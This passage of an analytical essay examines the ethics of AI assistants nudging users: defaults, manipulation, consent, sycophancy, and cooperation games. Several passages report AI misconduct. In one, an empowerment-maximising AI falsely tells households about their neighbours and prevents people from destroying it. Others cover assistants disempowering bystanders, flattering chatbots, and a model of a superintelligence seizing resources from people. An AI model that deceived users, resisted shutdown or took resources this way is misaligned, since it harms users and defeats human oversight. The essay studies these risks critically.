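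It is also lower for menus that are too long. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With 5 options, she gets what she wants 83% of the time, and the sum inside the logarithm is 3.5. The sum reaches its maximum of 5.3 with 19 options and falls to 2.8 with 100, because she then succeeds only 17% of the time. An AI that maximised empowerment in the 2005 sense would instead offer her as many options as possible.

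Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach. The AI didn't know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows that the idea can work in a very simple world with one person.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derived a similar formula from axioms, some of which resemble Pattanaik and Xu's. When every goal is certain, the formula gives the same ranking as counting, so it has the same weakness. If the AI's list treated catching the nine o'clock train and catching the next one as separate goals, the AI could increase a commuter's measured power by adding trains she doesn't need.

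Heitzig and Potham also expect some troubling behaviour. Where people would do better by cooperating but don't trust each other to, the AI might give them false beliefs about what the others will do. For instance, an assistant could falsely tell each household that all its neighbours are cutting their electricity use. This might help everyone achieve more, but it would still be manipulation on Noggle's account. They suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs. The AI would also usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since they could achieve less without it. A user might therefore be unable to get rid of the assistant for good, even though it protected her other options.

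An assistant that increases its user's power can also reduce somebody else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied a user, a bystander and an assistant in simulated grids with movable boxes. The assistant was trained to increase only the user's empowerment, using a measure closer to the 2005 one. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random. In one case, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run.

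Training the assistant to work out the user's goal and help with it was no safer. This assistant disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, most often when it could freeze the bystander in place.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant whose objective added it to the user's. In about half of the layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment. In the rest it made no significant difference, and users reached their own goals less often. Heitzig and Potham's objective goes further and gives extra weight to whoever has least power. With their 2025 settings, no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. A company that adopted such an objective would have to sell its customers an assistant that sometimes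 puts a stranger's interests ahead of theirs.

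## What gives anyone the right to steer other people's choices?

An influence can leave people free to choose and still be illegitimate. If a neighbour lets himself into a family's kitchen and moves the biscuits to the top shelf, the family can still reach them and may even eat better, but he had no right to do it. The company that renews the 1,000 electricity contracts has a better claim than the neighbour, because the households signed up for its assistant. But they asked it to renew their contracts, and it isn't obvious that this entitles the company to decide which tariff they should end up on.

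### Does somebody have to choose a default anyway?

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria argument, that some arrangement of the food is unavoidable, is also the usual defence of nudging in general. Sunstein wrote in *The Ethics of Influence* that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable". This assumes that the order and wording of options always affect what people choose.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes that assumption. Researchers must work hard to find two equivalent wordings that lead to very different choices, and some of these effects shrink with experience. Practised traders, for example, are less inclined than beginners to overvalue something just because they own it. For many choices, a company could pick any of several honest descriptions and get about the same result. This is a fair point about wording, but it doesn't help much with defaults,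 which decide the outcome for everyone who ignores the choice.

Koralus also objects that Sunstein uses the term "choice architecture" too broadly, applying it even to a steep hill or a gust of wind. If even the weather counts, then the fact that we can't escape choice architecture has no bearing on whether anyone may design it on purpose. Similarly, many old towns have a layout even though they grew up without a planner, so we wouldn't conclude that urban planning is inevitable just because towns have layouts.

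A company can often avoid setting a default by requiring an active choice. Koralus considers the possible objection that a form employees must complete before doing anything else is itself a little coercive. The form might also favour whichever option comes first. Software can deal with this by shuffling the order. If the assistant shows the fixed tariff first to a random half of the households, the order may still sway some of them, but it no longer pushes everyone towards the tariff that earns the company more.

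Active choice doesn't work for households that never reply. The inevitability argument is right in their case, because their old contracts run out on a set date and some default has to follow. But the company could still renew last year's tariff, pick the contract that is easiest to leave, or pick the one that most households want. The need for a default doesn't by itself give a company with a stake in the outcome the right to choose which one applies.

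Sunstein himself doesn't think inevitability justifies every nudge. He rules out those with illicit ends, such as helping powerful private groups, and he says officials should avoid manipulation and be transparent with citizens. Koralus replies that nudges then get no special exemption, and that we have to judge each one by its purpose and context, as we would any other policy.

### Better off by whose judgment?

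A more substantial justification is that steering helps people. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Ethical Nudging* that if welfare is our guide, ethics requires a good deal of nudging, even by governments. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This is meant to answer the charge of paternalism, because the planner doesn't impose his own idea of a good life.

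The argument works only if people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, the planner can tell what they would choose without the mistake, and the nudge brings them closer to that choice. Few people dispute that we make mistakes, and most of the criticism is about whether the planner can know what we would choose without them.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden argued that people's preferences often depend on the context in which they choose, and that economists have no good reason to assume a consistent set of "true" preferences underneath. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 households firmly prefer the fixed tariff, 300 firmly prefer the variable one, and the other 300 like whichever tariff they already have. Then 700 households will say they prefer the fixed tariff if it is the default, and 600 will say they prefer the variable one if that is the default.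 Either default would make most households better off as judged by themselves, so the company can't use that standard to choose between them.

In a 2018 comment on Sugden, Sunstein replied that many cases are easier than this. A driver who uses satellite navigation wants to reach an address and is glad of the directions. Someone trying to stop smoking may welcome help with self-control. He accepted that the standard is harder to apply when people have no clear preference beforehand, and in those cases we might ask them to choose actively. That seems right, but it means the welfare argument is weakest for people who haven't made up their minds, who are also the people defaults are likely to influence most.

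Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raised a different objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). Even if people have true preferences, a planner would need to know how large each person's biases are, what the person already does to correct them, and how the biases interact. Suppose a household on the variable tariff puts off paperwork and also exaggerates the danger of a price spike. The delay keeps it from buying insurance it doesn't need, so an assistant that corrected only the procrastination would leave it worse off.

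An AI assistant can know far more about a household than a ministry can, including its bills, its plans and what its members said last winter. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. If a family has chosen the fixed tariff five years in a row, the record doesn't show whether the family is sensibly cautious or still frightened by one bad bill. The assistant could ask, but its question might influence the answer.

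Sunstein's article is about governments, which voters can remove. A company that claims to act for its customers' welfare usually has another interest, and its customers can't vote it out. The welfare argument could still justify a default that the company sets for its customers' benefit, but not if the company first finds the most profitable tariff and then looks for evidence that households are happy with it.

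### Is a satisfied user a consenting one?

Recent research gives reasons to doubt that customers accept how an assistant treats them just because they rate it highly and keep coming back. A company might rely on such evidence to argue that it doesn't need a theory of welfare, because its customers can say whether they are satisfied.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could undermine a user's judgment in one of three ways:

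- The user could come to believe something false, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion.
- The user could hand over moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write in a break-up message.

To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

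Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. In the conversations that risked false beliefs, Claude often agreed too readily with what users already suspected, but seldom made things up. The users usually came looking for agreement.

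Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of user-rated conversations, and those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that treated approval as consent would therefore conclude that users consented more readily to the conversations most likely to undermine their judgment.

People's later reactions help explain why approval is a poor guide. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately; a typical phrase in the study was "it wasn't me". But most users who adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions, went on believing it. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

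The study measured the risk of bad influence rather than actual harm, and its models could see only what users wrote in a single conversation. The people who rate conversations may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may instead reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody. Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake, and it would be odd to protect people's judgment by ignoring what they say they want.

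An experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, distinguished how much people liked a chatbot from how much they learned from it. The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the design. Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

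People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one, so the default seems closer to the version that pleases people than to the one that makes them think hardest.

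The experiment doesn't show that the challenging chatbot gave better advice. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions, and each person had only one conversation. As Lee points out, someone who wants comfort after a hard day may be right to prefer a chatbot that doesn't argue.

Other trials found that a chatbot's agreement affects what people intend to do. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes three of them. In two, participants read about disputes in which they were supposedly in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that people who received affirmation became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also had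 more confidence in the chatbot, but the other person in the dispute, who might have been owed an apology, had no chance to rate the conversation.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Lee recounts that OpenAI attributed this partly to having added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Each rating may have been sincere, but users were judging single answers, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted a more flattering chatbot.

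The stakes can be high. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, about 80 (17.8%) said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner.

Asking people what kind of influence they want before it starts would be a better test of consent. A user could choose how much the assistant should challenge her, as Lee suggests, and then review that choice a few weeks later. She would be judging the arrangement itself, at a time when the assistant wasn't agreeing with her.

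### Do nudges save reflection or replace it?

Both critics and defenders of nudging appeal to autonomy, which means roughly that people govern their own lives. Hausman and Welch worried that nudges weaken people's control over their own deliberation. Sunstein thinks that respect for autonomy requires a lot of nudging, partly because nudges let people save their time and attention for what matters most to them. For example, a woman who lets an assistant handle her electricity contract may spend the evening deciding whether to change careers.

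This argument is good as long as she has decided that the contract matters less and somebody handles it properly. The first condition fails if the assistant gradually takes over decisions that she never meant to delegate. Sharma and colleagues see no problem in handing an AI low-stakes or technical tasks, or even in losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, because people can live by their values without it. But they worry when people hand over decisions that express their values. Some users, for example, kept asking Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, over 50 to 100 exchanges.

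The second condition fails if people stop checking. Kyle Orland's report for Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, describes experiments with 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials. Participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. If that carried over to daily life, people who used AI to save themselves reflection would often miss errors they could have caught. But people also accept a lot of bad advice from friends and newspapers, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that AI leaves them less autonomous.

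A nudge can also affect which of their own desires a person acts on. Harry Frankfurt distinguished what people want from what they want to want. Suppose a driver for a ride-hailing app decides to go home to his family, and as he logs off, the app notifies him that two more trips would match last week's earnings. He does want the money, so the message didn't create that desire. But if he would rather be someone who gets home for dinner, it has strengthened the desire he doesn't identify with, just when he had overcome it. The same reminder would be much easier to defend on Monday morning, when he was planning his week.

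Koralus thinks AI greatly sharpens the conflict between getting things done and governing oneself. As life becomes more complicated, people who refuse AI help may be unable to act effectively, while those who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life". He also worries about society as a whole, because people learn by trying different things and correcting each other, and they would do less of this if a few systems steered everyone towards the same answers. He proposes AI that helps users by asking good questions, as Socrates did, instead of guiding them to an answer picked in advance.

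However, answering questions takes attention, which people were already short of. Few households want to work through a series of questions about their electricity. It seems more sensible to let people choose which decisions they want to think through, use defaults for the rest, and make an exception when the assistant has reason to believe that a routine decision has become important.

### What if the company means well?

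The arguments so far judge an influence by its effects on the person. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political thought, asks who holds the power. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference. Pettit still considers him unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The slave therefore has to take care to keep the master's goodwill.

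On this view, it isn't enough for the company to choose the tariff that most households want. Pettit counts manipulation as a kind of interference, along with force and threats. A company that can rewrite its messages at will and change the default overnight has the power to interfere in this way, even if it has always used that power well.

A business has little power over customers who can easily leave, so this argument doesn't make nearly every business a tyrant. A corner shop could double its prices tomorrow, but nobody thinks it dominates its customers, who can walk across the street to another shop. A household that has given one assistant five years of instructions, passwords and standing permissions is more exposed, and an employee who has to use whatever assistant her employer provides is more exposed still.

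Pettit doesn't conclude that nobody should have power. He thinks that a government can interfere without dominating if citizens share control over it and can contest what it does. Similar control over an AI's defaults might include the following:

- Each household can set its own default, and the company can't reset it.
- The company announces changes to the general default in advance, and households can refuse them without losing the service.
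- Somebody independent of the company can hear complaints and reverse a change.
- Households can take their instructions and records to a rival.

The first, second and fourth of these protect people who pay attention, but do little for the households that never open a message, which are also the ones that defaults affect most. Those households need somebody else to exercise control for them, such as a regulator or an elected customer panel that can block a change. An independent body could also make bad decisions, but it wouldn't earn more when households took the variable tariff.

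OpenAI's rules for its models, published as the *Model Spec* (2025), show how far current practice is from this. One of its principles is that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a narrower division of control, in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within whatever limits remain.

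For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Spec, and adopted some changes where the two disagreed. The article states that "no single person or institution should define" how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The survey gave people some influence, which was better than not asking them. But on Pettit's account it gave them no control, because OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, just as a kind master who consults his servants still makes the decisions.

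The latest revision, from 29 October 2026, is another example. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that it moved a principle about controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions from the top level, which users can't override, to one they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it might make little practical difference. It arguably gives users more say, but OpenAI granted it and could take it back.

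### Reasons that people can demand

The German philosopher Rainer Forst starts from a similar worry about arbitrary power but focuses on reasons. He argues that everyone has a right to justification, meaning that nobody should have to live under rules or arrangements that others can't justify to them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims a privilege they would deny to others, and general, so that everybody affected could share them.

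"We earn more from the variable tariff" fails the first requirement, because the company wouldn't accept the same reason from a bank that signed it up for the most expensive loan by default. "Most households prefer the fixed tariff, and you can change it with one click" is a much better reason. It might still fail for a household that the company knows is in the minority, since there is less excuse for treating every household as typical when the assistant can tell them apart.

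Forst also wants an actual exchange of reasons when people demand one, so a company can't just imagine what its customers would accept. This matters most at work, where people can't easily avoid their employer's software and usually have no vote on who manages them. An employer that sets the office printers to black and white can give reasons that nearly all staff would share, and needs to discuss them only if somebody objects. Humu, an American start-up, sold a more intrusive system that used AI to analyse staff surveys and then sent individual employees emails and texts nudging them towards particular behaviour. Forst's view would require an employer to give its reasons in writing before using such a system, and to discuss the plan with staff or their works council if they asked. The staff, not the employer, would decide whether the written reasons were good enough.

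There are three practical objections. Nobody can deliberate about each of the thousands of small choices in a piece of software, but a company could discuss kinds of nudges, such as whether it may use survey answers to target individuals, and leave the details alone until somebody complains. Staff might also reject a nudge that protects people outside the company, such as a default that cuts pollution. Forst has an answer to this, because general reasons have to include the outsiders too. Finally, an employer can consult staff just for show. I see no equally good answer to this objection, except that employees with legal rights to block a decision are harder to ignore.

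### Can people see what the company is doing?

People can't demand reasons for an influence they don't know about. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required that principles of justice be public, so that everyone could know and accept them, and know that others did too. Thaler and Sunstein borrowed the idea for nudges, arguing that a government shouldn't adopt any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

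Bovens thought a watchful person should be able to unmask each nudge as it happens. For him, a general announcement wasn't enough, because a government could tell everybody that it uses subliminal messages on television and viewers would still be unable to spot any particular message. A shopper who knows about the cafeteria trick, by contrast, can look at the counter and see that the fruit is in front.

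AI assistants make Bovens's condition hard to meet. If a company's assistant writes a different renewal message for each household, a watchful customer sees only her own and can't tell which sentences the company chose in order to influence her. To unmask the nudge, she would need to know the assistant's goal, which facts about her it used, and what it told other customers. The company could keep a record of this and show it to her on request. Few customers would ask, but journalists and regulators could check a sample, and the company would know this.

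Many defaults keep working after disclosure, but that doesn't justify them. A company could announce on every page that it lists the variable tariff first because it earns more that way. If customers had nowhere else to go, the announcement wouldn't give the company any right to do it. Requiring companies to be open about their influence only deters those that would be ashamed to explain it.

### What do developers tell their models about influence?

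OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, which is a form of publicity. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 revision, organises the rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear. It may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

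The new Spec also addresses guessing what people would want on reflection. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and help her think. It should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

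This rule conflicts with the welfare argument for defaults, which relies on such predictions. If the assistant signs a household up for the fixed tariff because the household would prefer it on reflection, it is treating its own prediction as the household's decision. The rule works well when the user is there to answer. When a household never replies, the assistant has to act on a guess, and the most it can do is choose an option the household can easily undo.

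OpenAI explained this restraint in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, it wrote, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants its models to follow a chain of command instead, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment, a contrast Mowshowitz also draws. It tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test is close to Thaler and Sunstein's version of publicity. The constitution also notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards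 its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

The two documents agree on much, but they mostly govern what a model does in conversation. The company decides which features are on by default, what the subscription costs and whose products appear in the catalogue. A model could follow every rule about honest persuasion and still operate inside an app whose default settings serve the company.

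Models also don't always behave as the documents intend. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had already asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Yet in the bookshop experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both promoted sponsored books when the shop instructed them to. Perhaps the agenda was the shop's and not the model's, but this makes little difference to a customer who ends up with a sponsored book.

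### Does it matter who pays?

A company can make money from advice without losing the right to give it. People pay doctors and accountants and still have good reason to trust them. The problem arises when the adviser's pay depends on which advice the customer follows.

Suppose a supplier pays the assistant's owner €30 for each household that takes the variable tariff. If a household would save €20 on the fixed one, honest advice saves the household €20 but loses the owner €30. Advertising creates the same conflict whenever payment affects what the assistant recommends. An advert clearly separated from an honest answer is less troubling, but the owner still has a reason to keep people chatting longer so they see more adverts.

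Subscriptions remove the outside payer, and they fit Sugden's view of legitimate nudging. He thinks customers who know they make mistakes may reasonably pay extra for a well-designed set of choices, and that both sides then benefit. But a subscription company wants its customers to stay, which isn't quite the same as wanting them to choose well. For example, a company might charge €120 a year and have unwelcome advice to give that would save each customer €50. If the advice annoys one customer in 20 enough to cancel a year early, the company loses an average of €6 per customer and gets none of the €50.

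Over time, good advice may bring in more customers than it drives away, but only if customers can recognise it. Hall and Hart's participants felt that they learned more from the chatbot that challenged them, so they could partly tell the difference, but they were keener to go back to the one that agreed with them. A subscription therefore gives a developer a better claim to be working for its users than a commission does, but the claim would be stronger if the developer also checked, some months later, how users' decisions had turned out.

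## Could AI influence sustain cooperation without coercion?

One household's choice of tariff hardly affects its neighbours, but some arrangements work only if many people take part. Suppose the cable serving the 1,000 households overloads between six and seven on winter evenings. If enough of them charge their cars or run their washing machines later, everybody avoids a power cut. An assistant could make the later time the default, explain why it matters, or pay a small credit. Whether the arrangement lasts without force depends largely on what a household gains by leaving it.

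### When does nobody gain by leaving?

Some arrangements are self-enforcing. Once everyone in a country drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a crash. An AI system could help people settle on a convention like this, for instance by suggesting the same meeting point to a scattered group of friends, and it would not need to influence them further.

The evening peak is different, because a household that changes nothing also avoids the power cut if enough others help. Taking the benefit without contributing is called free riding. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each of four players typically gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. If everyone puts in everything, each player gets 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the others give everything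 gets 44, and the others get 24 each. Each player therefore does better by keeping their tokens, but if all four do, they end up with only 20 each.

### Why do contributions fall?

People usually start such games fairly generously and then give less each round. Fischbacher and Gächter investigated why in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009). They had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds in changing groups, and separately asked them how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing whatever the others did.

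The free riders speed up the decline, but it would happen without them because, on average, people gave slightly less than they expected others to give. If each round's average contribution is 90% of the last, a group that starts at 10 tokens will be giving about 3.5 after ten more rounds. At 98%, it would still be giving about 8.2. An influence that made people match each other slightly more fully could therefore slow the decline considerably, provided it kept working.

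Better information alone wouldn't sustain cooperation. If an assistant honestly reported what the neighbours contributed, each household would still contribute slightly less than that. In the 90% example, the assistant could keep contributions steady by overstating them by 11% every round, but that would be deception.

### Do people need the threat of punishment?

The best-known remedy in these experiments is punishment. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), 112 students played ten rounds of the game without punishment and ten in which they could punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Each punishment point cost the punisher tokens and took away a tenth of the other player's earnings for that round.

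In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the final round was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. In groups that changed every round, the average was 1.9 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. People who gave far less than the others received the most punishment, even though punishing earned no money. When the experimenters removed the option to punish, contributions dropped immediately, so ten rounds of cooperation had not created a habit that lasted without the threat.

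On Wertheimer's account, this might not count as coercion if the players had a duty to contribute, but it is still a threat.

Cooperation was harder in some ways in the laboratory than in ordinary life, because the students were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other. In other experiments, people have kept contributions up by expressing disapproval, giving advice, or grouping themselves with others who contribute. An assistant could help with all of these, although being left out of a group can also be a penalty.

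Communities outside the laboratory often combine cooperation with mild punishment. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed successfully, some for centuries. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule needed little other enforcement, because whoever was due a good spot had a strong reason to be there and defend it.

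Most of Ostrom's cases needed penalties for breaking the rules, not only a well-designed rota. In some Japanese villages, guards patrolled the common land and could demand money or sake from people who broke the rules. Repeated or serious offences could lead to ostracism. Ostrom listed such graduated sanctions, which start small and become harsher, among the features that long-lasting arrangements share. The guards answered to the people bound by the rules, who could usually take part in changing them.

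Ostrom's cases suggest that cooperation can last with very little force, but seldom with none. Small penalties reassure people that they won't be the only ones following the rules. An AI assistant could make such a system cheaper to run, since smart meters can replace patrols. Households would still have to agree on the penalty, because a company that imposed one by itself would lack the consent that made the arrangements in Ostrom's cases acceptable.

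### Can a default or a conversation replace the threat?

A default can solve a free-riding problem when leaving is more trouble than it is worth. In the earlier model, opting out takes a household time and effort worth €20. If the inconvenience of charging the car later is equivalent to only €10 a year, even an attentive household has no reason to leave, and no one has to enforce the arrangement. This is probably the most promising way for AI influence to sustain cooperation without threats. But it depends on the effort of opting out, which a personal agent could reduce to almost nothing.

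The experimental evidence is mixed. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) summarises earlier studies of people. Cooperative defaults raised contributions in ordinary public goods games, but had weaker and less consistent effects in games where the group had to reach a target. In a game about taking from a shared resource, a default changed how much people took at first, but the effect faded over later rounds once the experimenters removed the default.

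Their own experiment tested seven AI models, which chose how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a common fund. In the resource game, pre-filling a number and telling the model it "can change" it raised the probability of choosing that number by 53 percentage points on average. The increase was 70 points when the text presented the number as the system's suggestion, and 42 points when the text invited the model to select whatever number it preferred. This invitation weakened both cooperative and harmful defaults. If agents made such decisions for whole neighbourhoods, one sentence in a supplier's interface could change how much all the neighbourhoods took. The experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether the effect would last.

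*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* tested AI persuasion for longer, with 1,283 people playing five rounds in groups of about five. Each player got 10 tokens a round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player to prevent an imaginary flood. If it fell short, everyone had an 80% chance of losing the tokens they had kept. Some players first read a fixed message or talked to an AI that argued for giving either more or less.

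| Influence on the players | Rounds out of five in which the group met its target | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI arguing for more | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Personalised AI arguing for more | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI arguing for less | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Personalised AI arguing for less | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

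The AI that encouraged cooperation helped mostly in the first round, but its effect faded even though players talked to it every round. The AI that encouraged selfishness had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game. It also left people poorer on average, because their groups failed more often.

The study's design may explain part of this asymmetry. The selfish AI typically suggested giving 2 or 3 tokens less, while the cooperative one suggested giving only 1 more. Groups without an AI already gave slightly more than they needed to on average, so there was little room for improvement.

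The target also made cooperation partly self-enforcing. If the other four players give 24 tokens, a player who adds 6 brings the group to the target of 30 and keeps 4, while one who adds nothing has only a 20% chance of keeping 10, or 2 on average. But if nobody else gives anything, a single player can't reach the target and has no reason to try. An AI could help a group move from giving nothing to reaching the target, and it might do more good in this kind of game than in one where players always do better by not contributing.

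A broader review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that whether AI strengthens or erodes cooperation depends on the structure of the game, the AI's position in the group and the surrounding rules.

### When can an incentive backfire?

If defaults and arguments aren't enough, the company could charge households a small fee for using power at the peak. A field experiment suggests this might make matters worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3 at the time) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

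| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual explanation is that the fine turned lateness into a service parents could buy, so they felt less guilty about keeping a teacher waiting. Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed that the fine gave parents information. The contract had never stated what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. Once they learned that the penalty was 10 shekels, they had less to fear, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

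Ten day-care centres are too few to generalise from safely. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described a similar situation to people in an online survey. In the respondents' answers, the fine reduced lateness, which returned to its original level when the fine ended. The researchers found very little sign of crowding out. They acknowledge that imagining a fine isn't the same as paying one, but the conflicting results leave it uncertain how often such effects occur. A large enough fine would presumably have made the parents in Haifa arrive on time.

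For the electricity company, the risk is greatest if households already save power out of consideration for each other. They might take a token fee to mean that being inconsiderate costs 50 cents, and cancelling the fee might not restore the old attitude.

### Would the company stay gentle?

A company that begins with friendly reminders may have good reason to turn to threats when the reminders stop working. Suppose the grid operator pays it €10 for every household that avoids the peak. If 350 households take part with reminders alone, and a threat to withdraw the assistant would raise this to 900, the threat brings in an extra €5,500. If each customer is worth €50 to the company, it loses money on the threat only if more than 110 households leave because of it. The risk is smaller for a company whose customers can't easily leave.

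Competition makes it easier for people to leave an assistant, but it can also undermine cooperation. A rival assistant could attract customers by promising that they would never have to wait to charge their cars. In the flood game, encouragement to be selfish worked better and for longer than encouragement to cooperate, so the rival might also find it easier to influence people. Outsiders can interfere too. Koralus points out that when a central system uses fixed criteria to decide what people see, others have an incentive to exploit those criteria. Agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

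These pressures might look different if the influencer were an AI far more powerful than any government. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, modelled when such an AI would trade with people and when it would take what it wanted. His AI gives human welfare no weight at all. It wants a resource that people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips, and he makes people's position weaker in each version:

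| People's position | What the AI does | When |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing the AI costs them less than putting up with the theft |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival AI | Takes a part | The AI is patient enough |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Takes a part, like a tax | The AI is patient enough |
| They meet it once and produce only what they need until it pays | Pays in advance | The AI values later delivery more than leaving them alone |

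Patience matters because taking everything reduces what people produce later. Let *S* be the AI's gain from taking everything now, *s* its gain in each later period after doing so, and *T* its gain in every period if it takes only a part. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. It holds back if:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

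If *S* is 100, *s* is 20 and *T* is 60, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least 0.5. The worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it next year could be very impatient.

An AI that takes part of what people make is still robbing them, even if it leaves them enough to keep working. In this model, the AI trades only if people can punish it or withhold what they produce, so non-coercive behaviour depends on people having power of their own.

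The model also treats humanity as a single player, but withholding production is another public goods problem, since each producer would gain by selling to the AI while the others held out. Withholding also works only if the AI wants something that people make. Thompson argues that an AI might leave zinc production to people even if it were better at it, because its time would be more valuable elsewhere. That argument weakens if the AI can build simple machines that do the work for less than it costs to feed a person.

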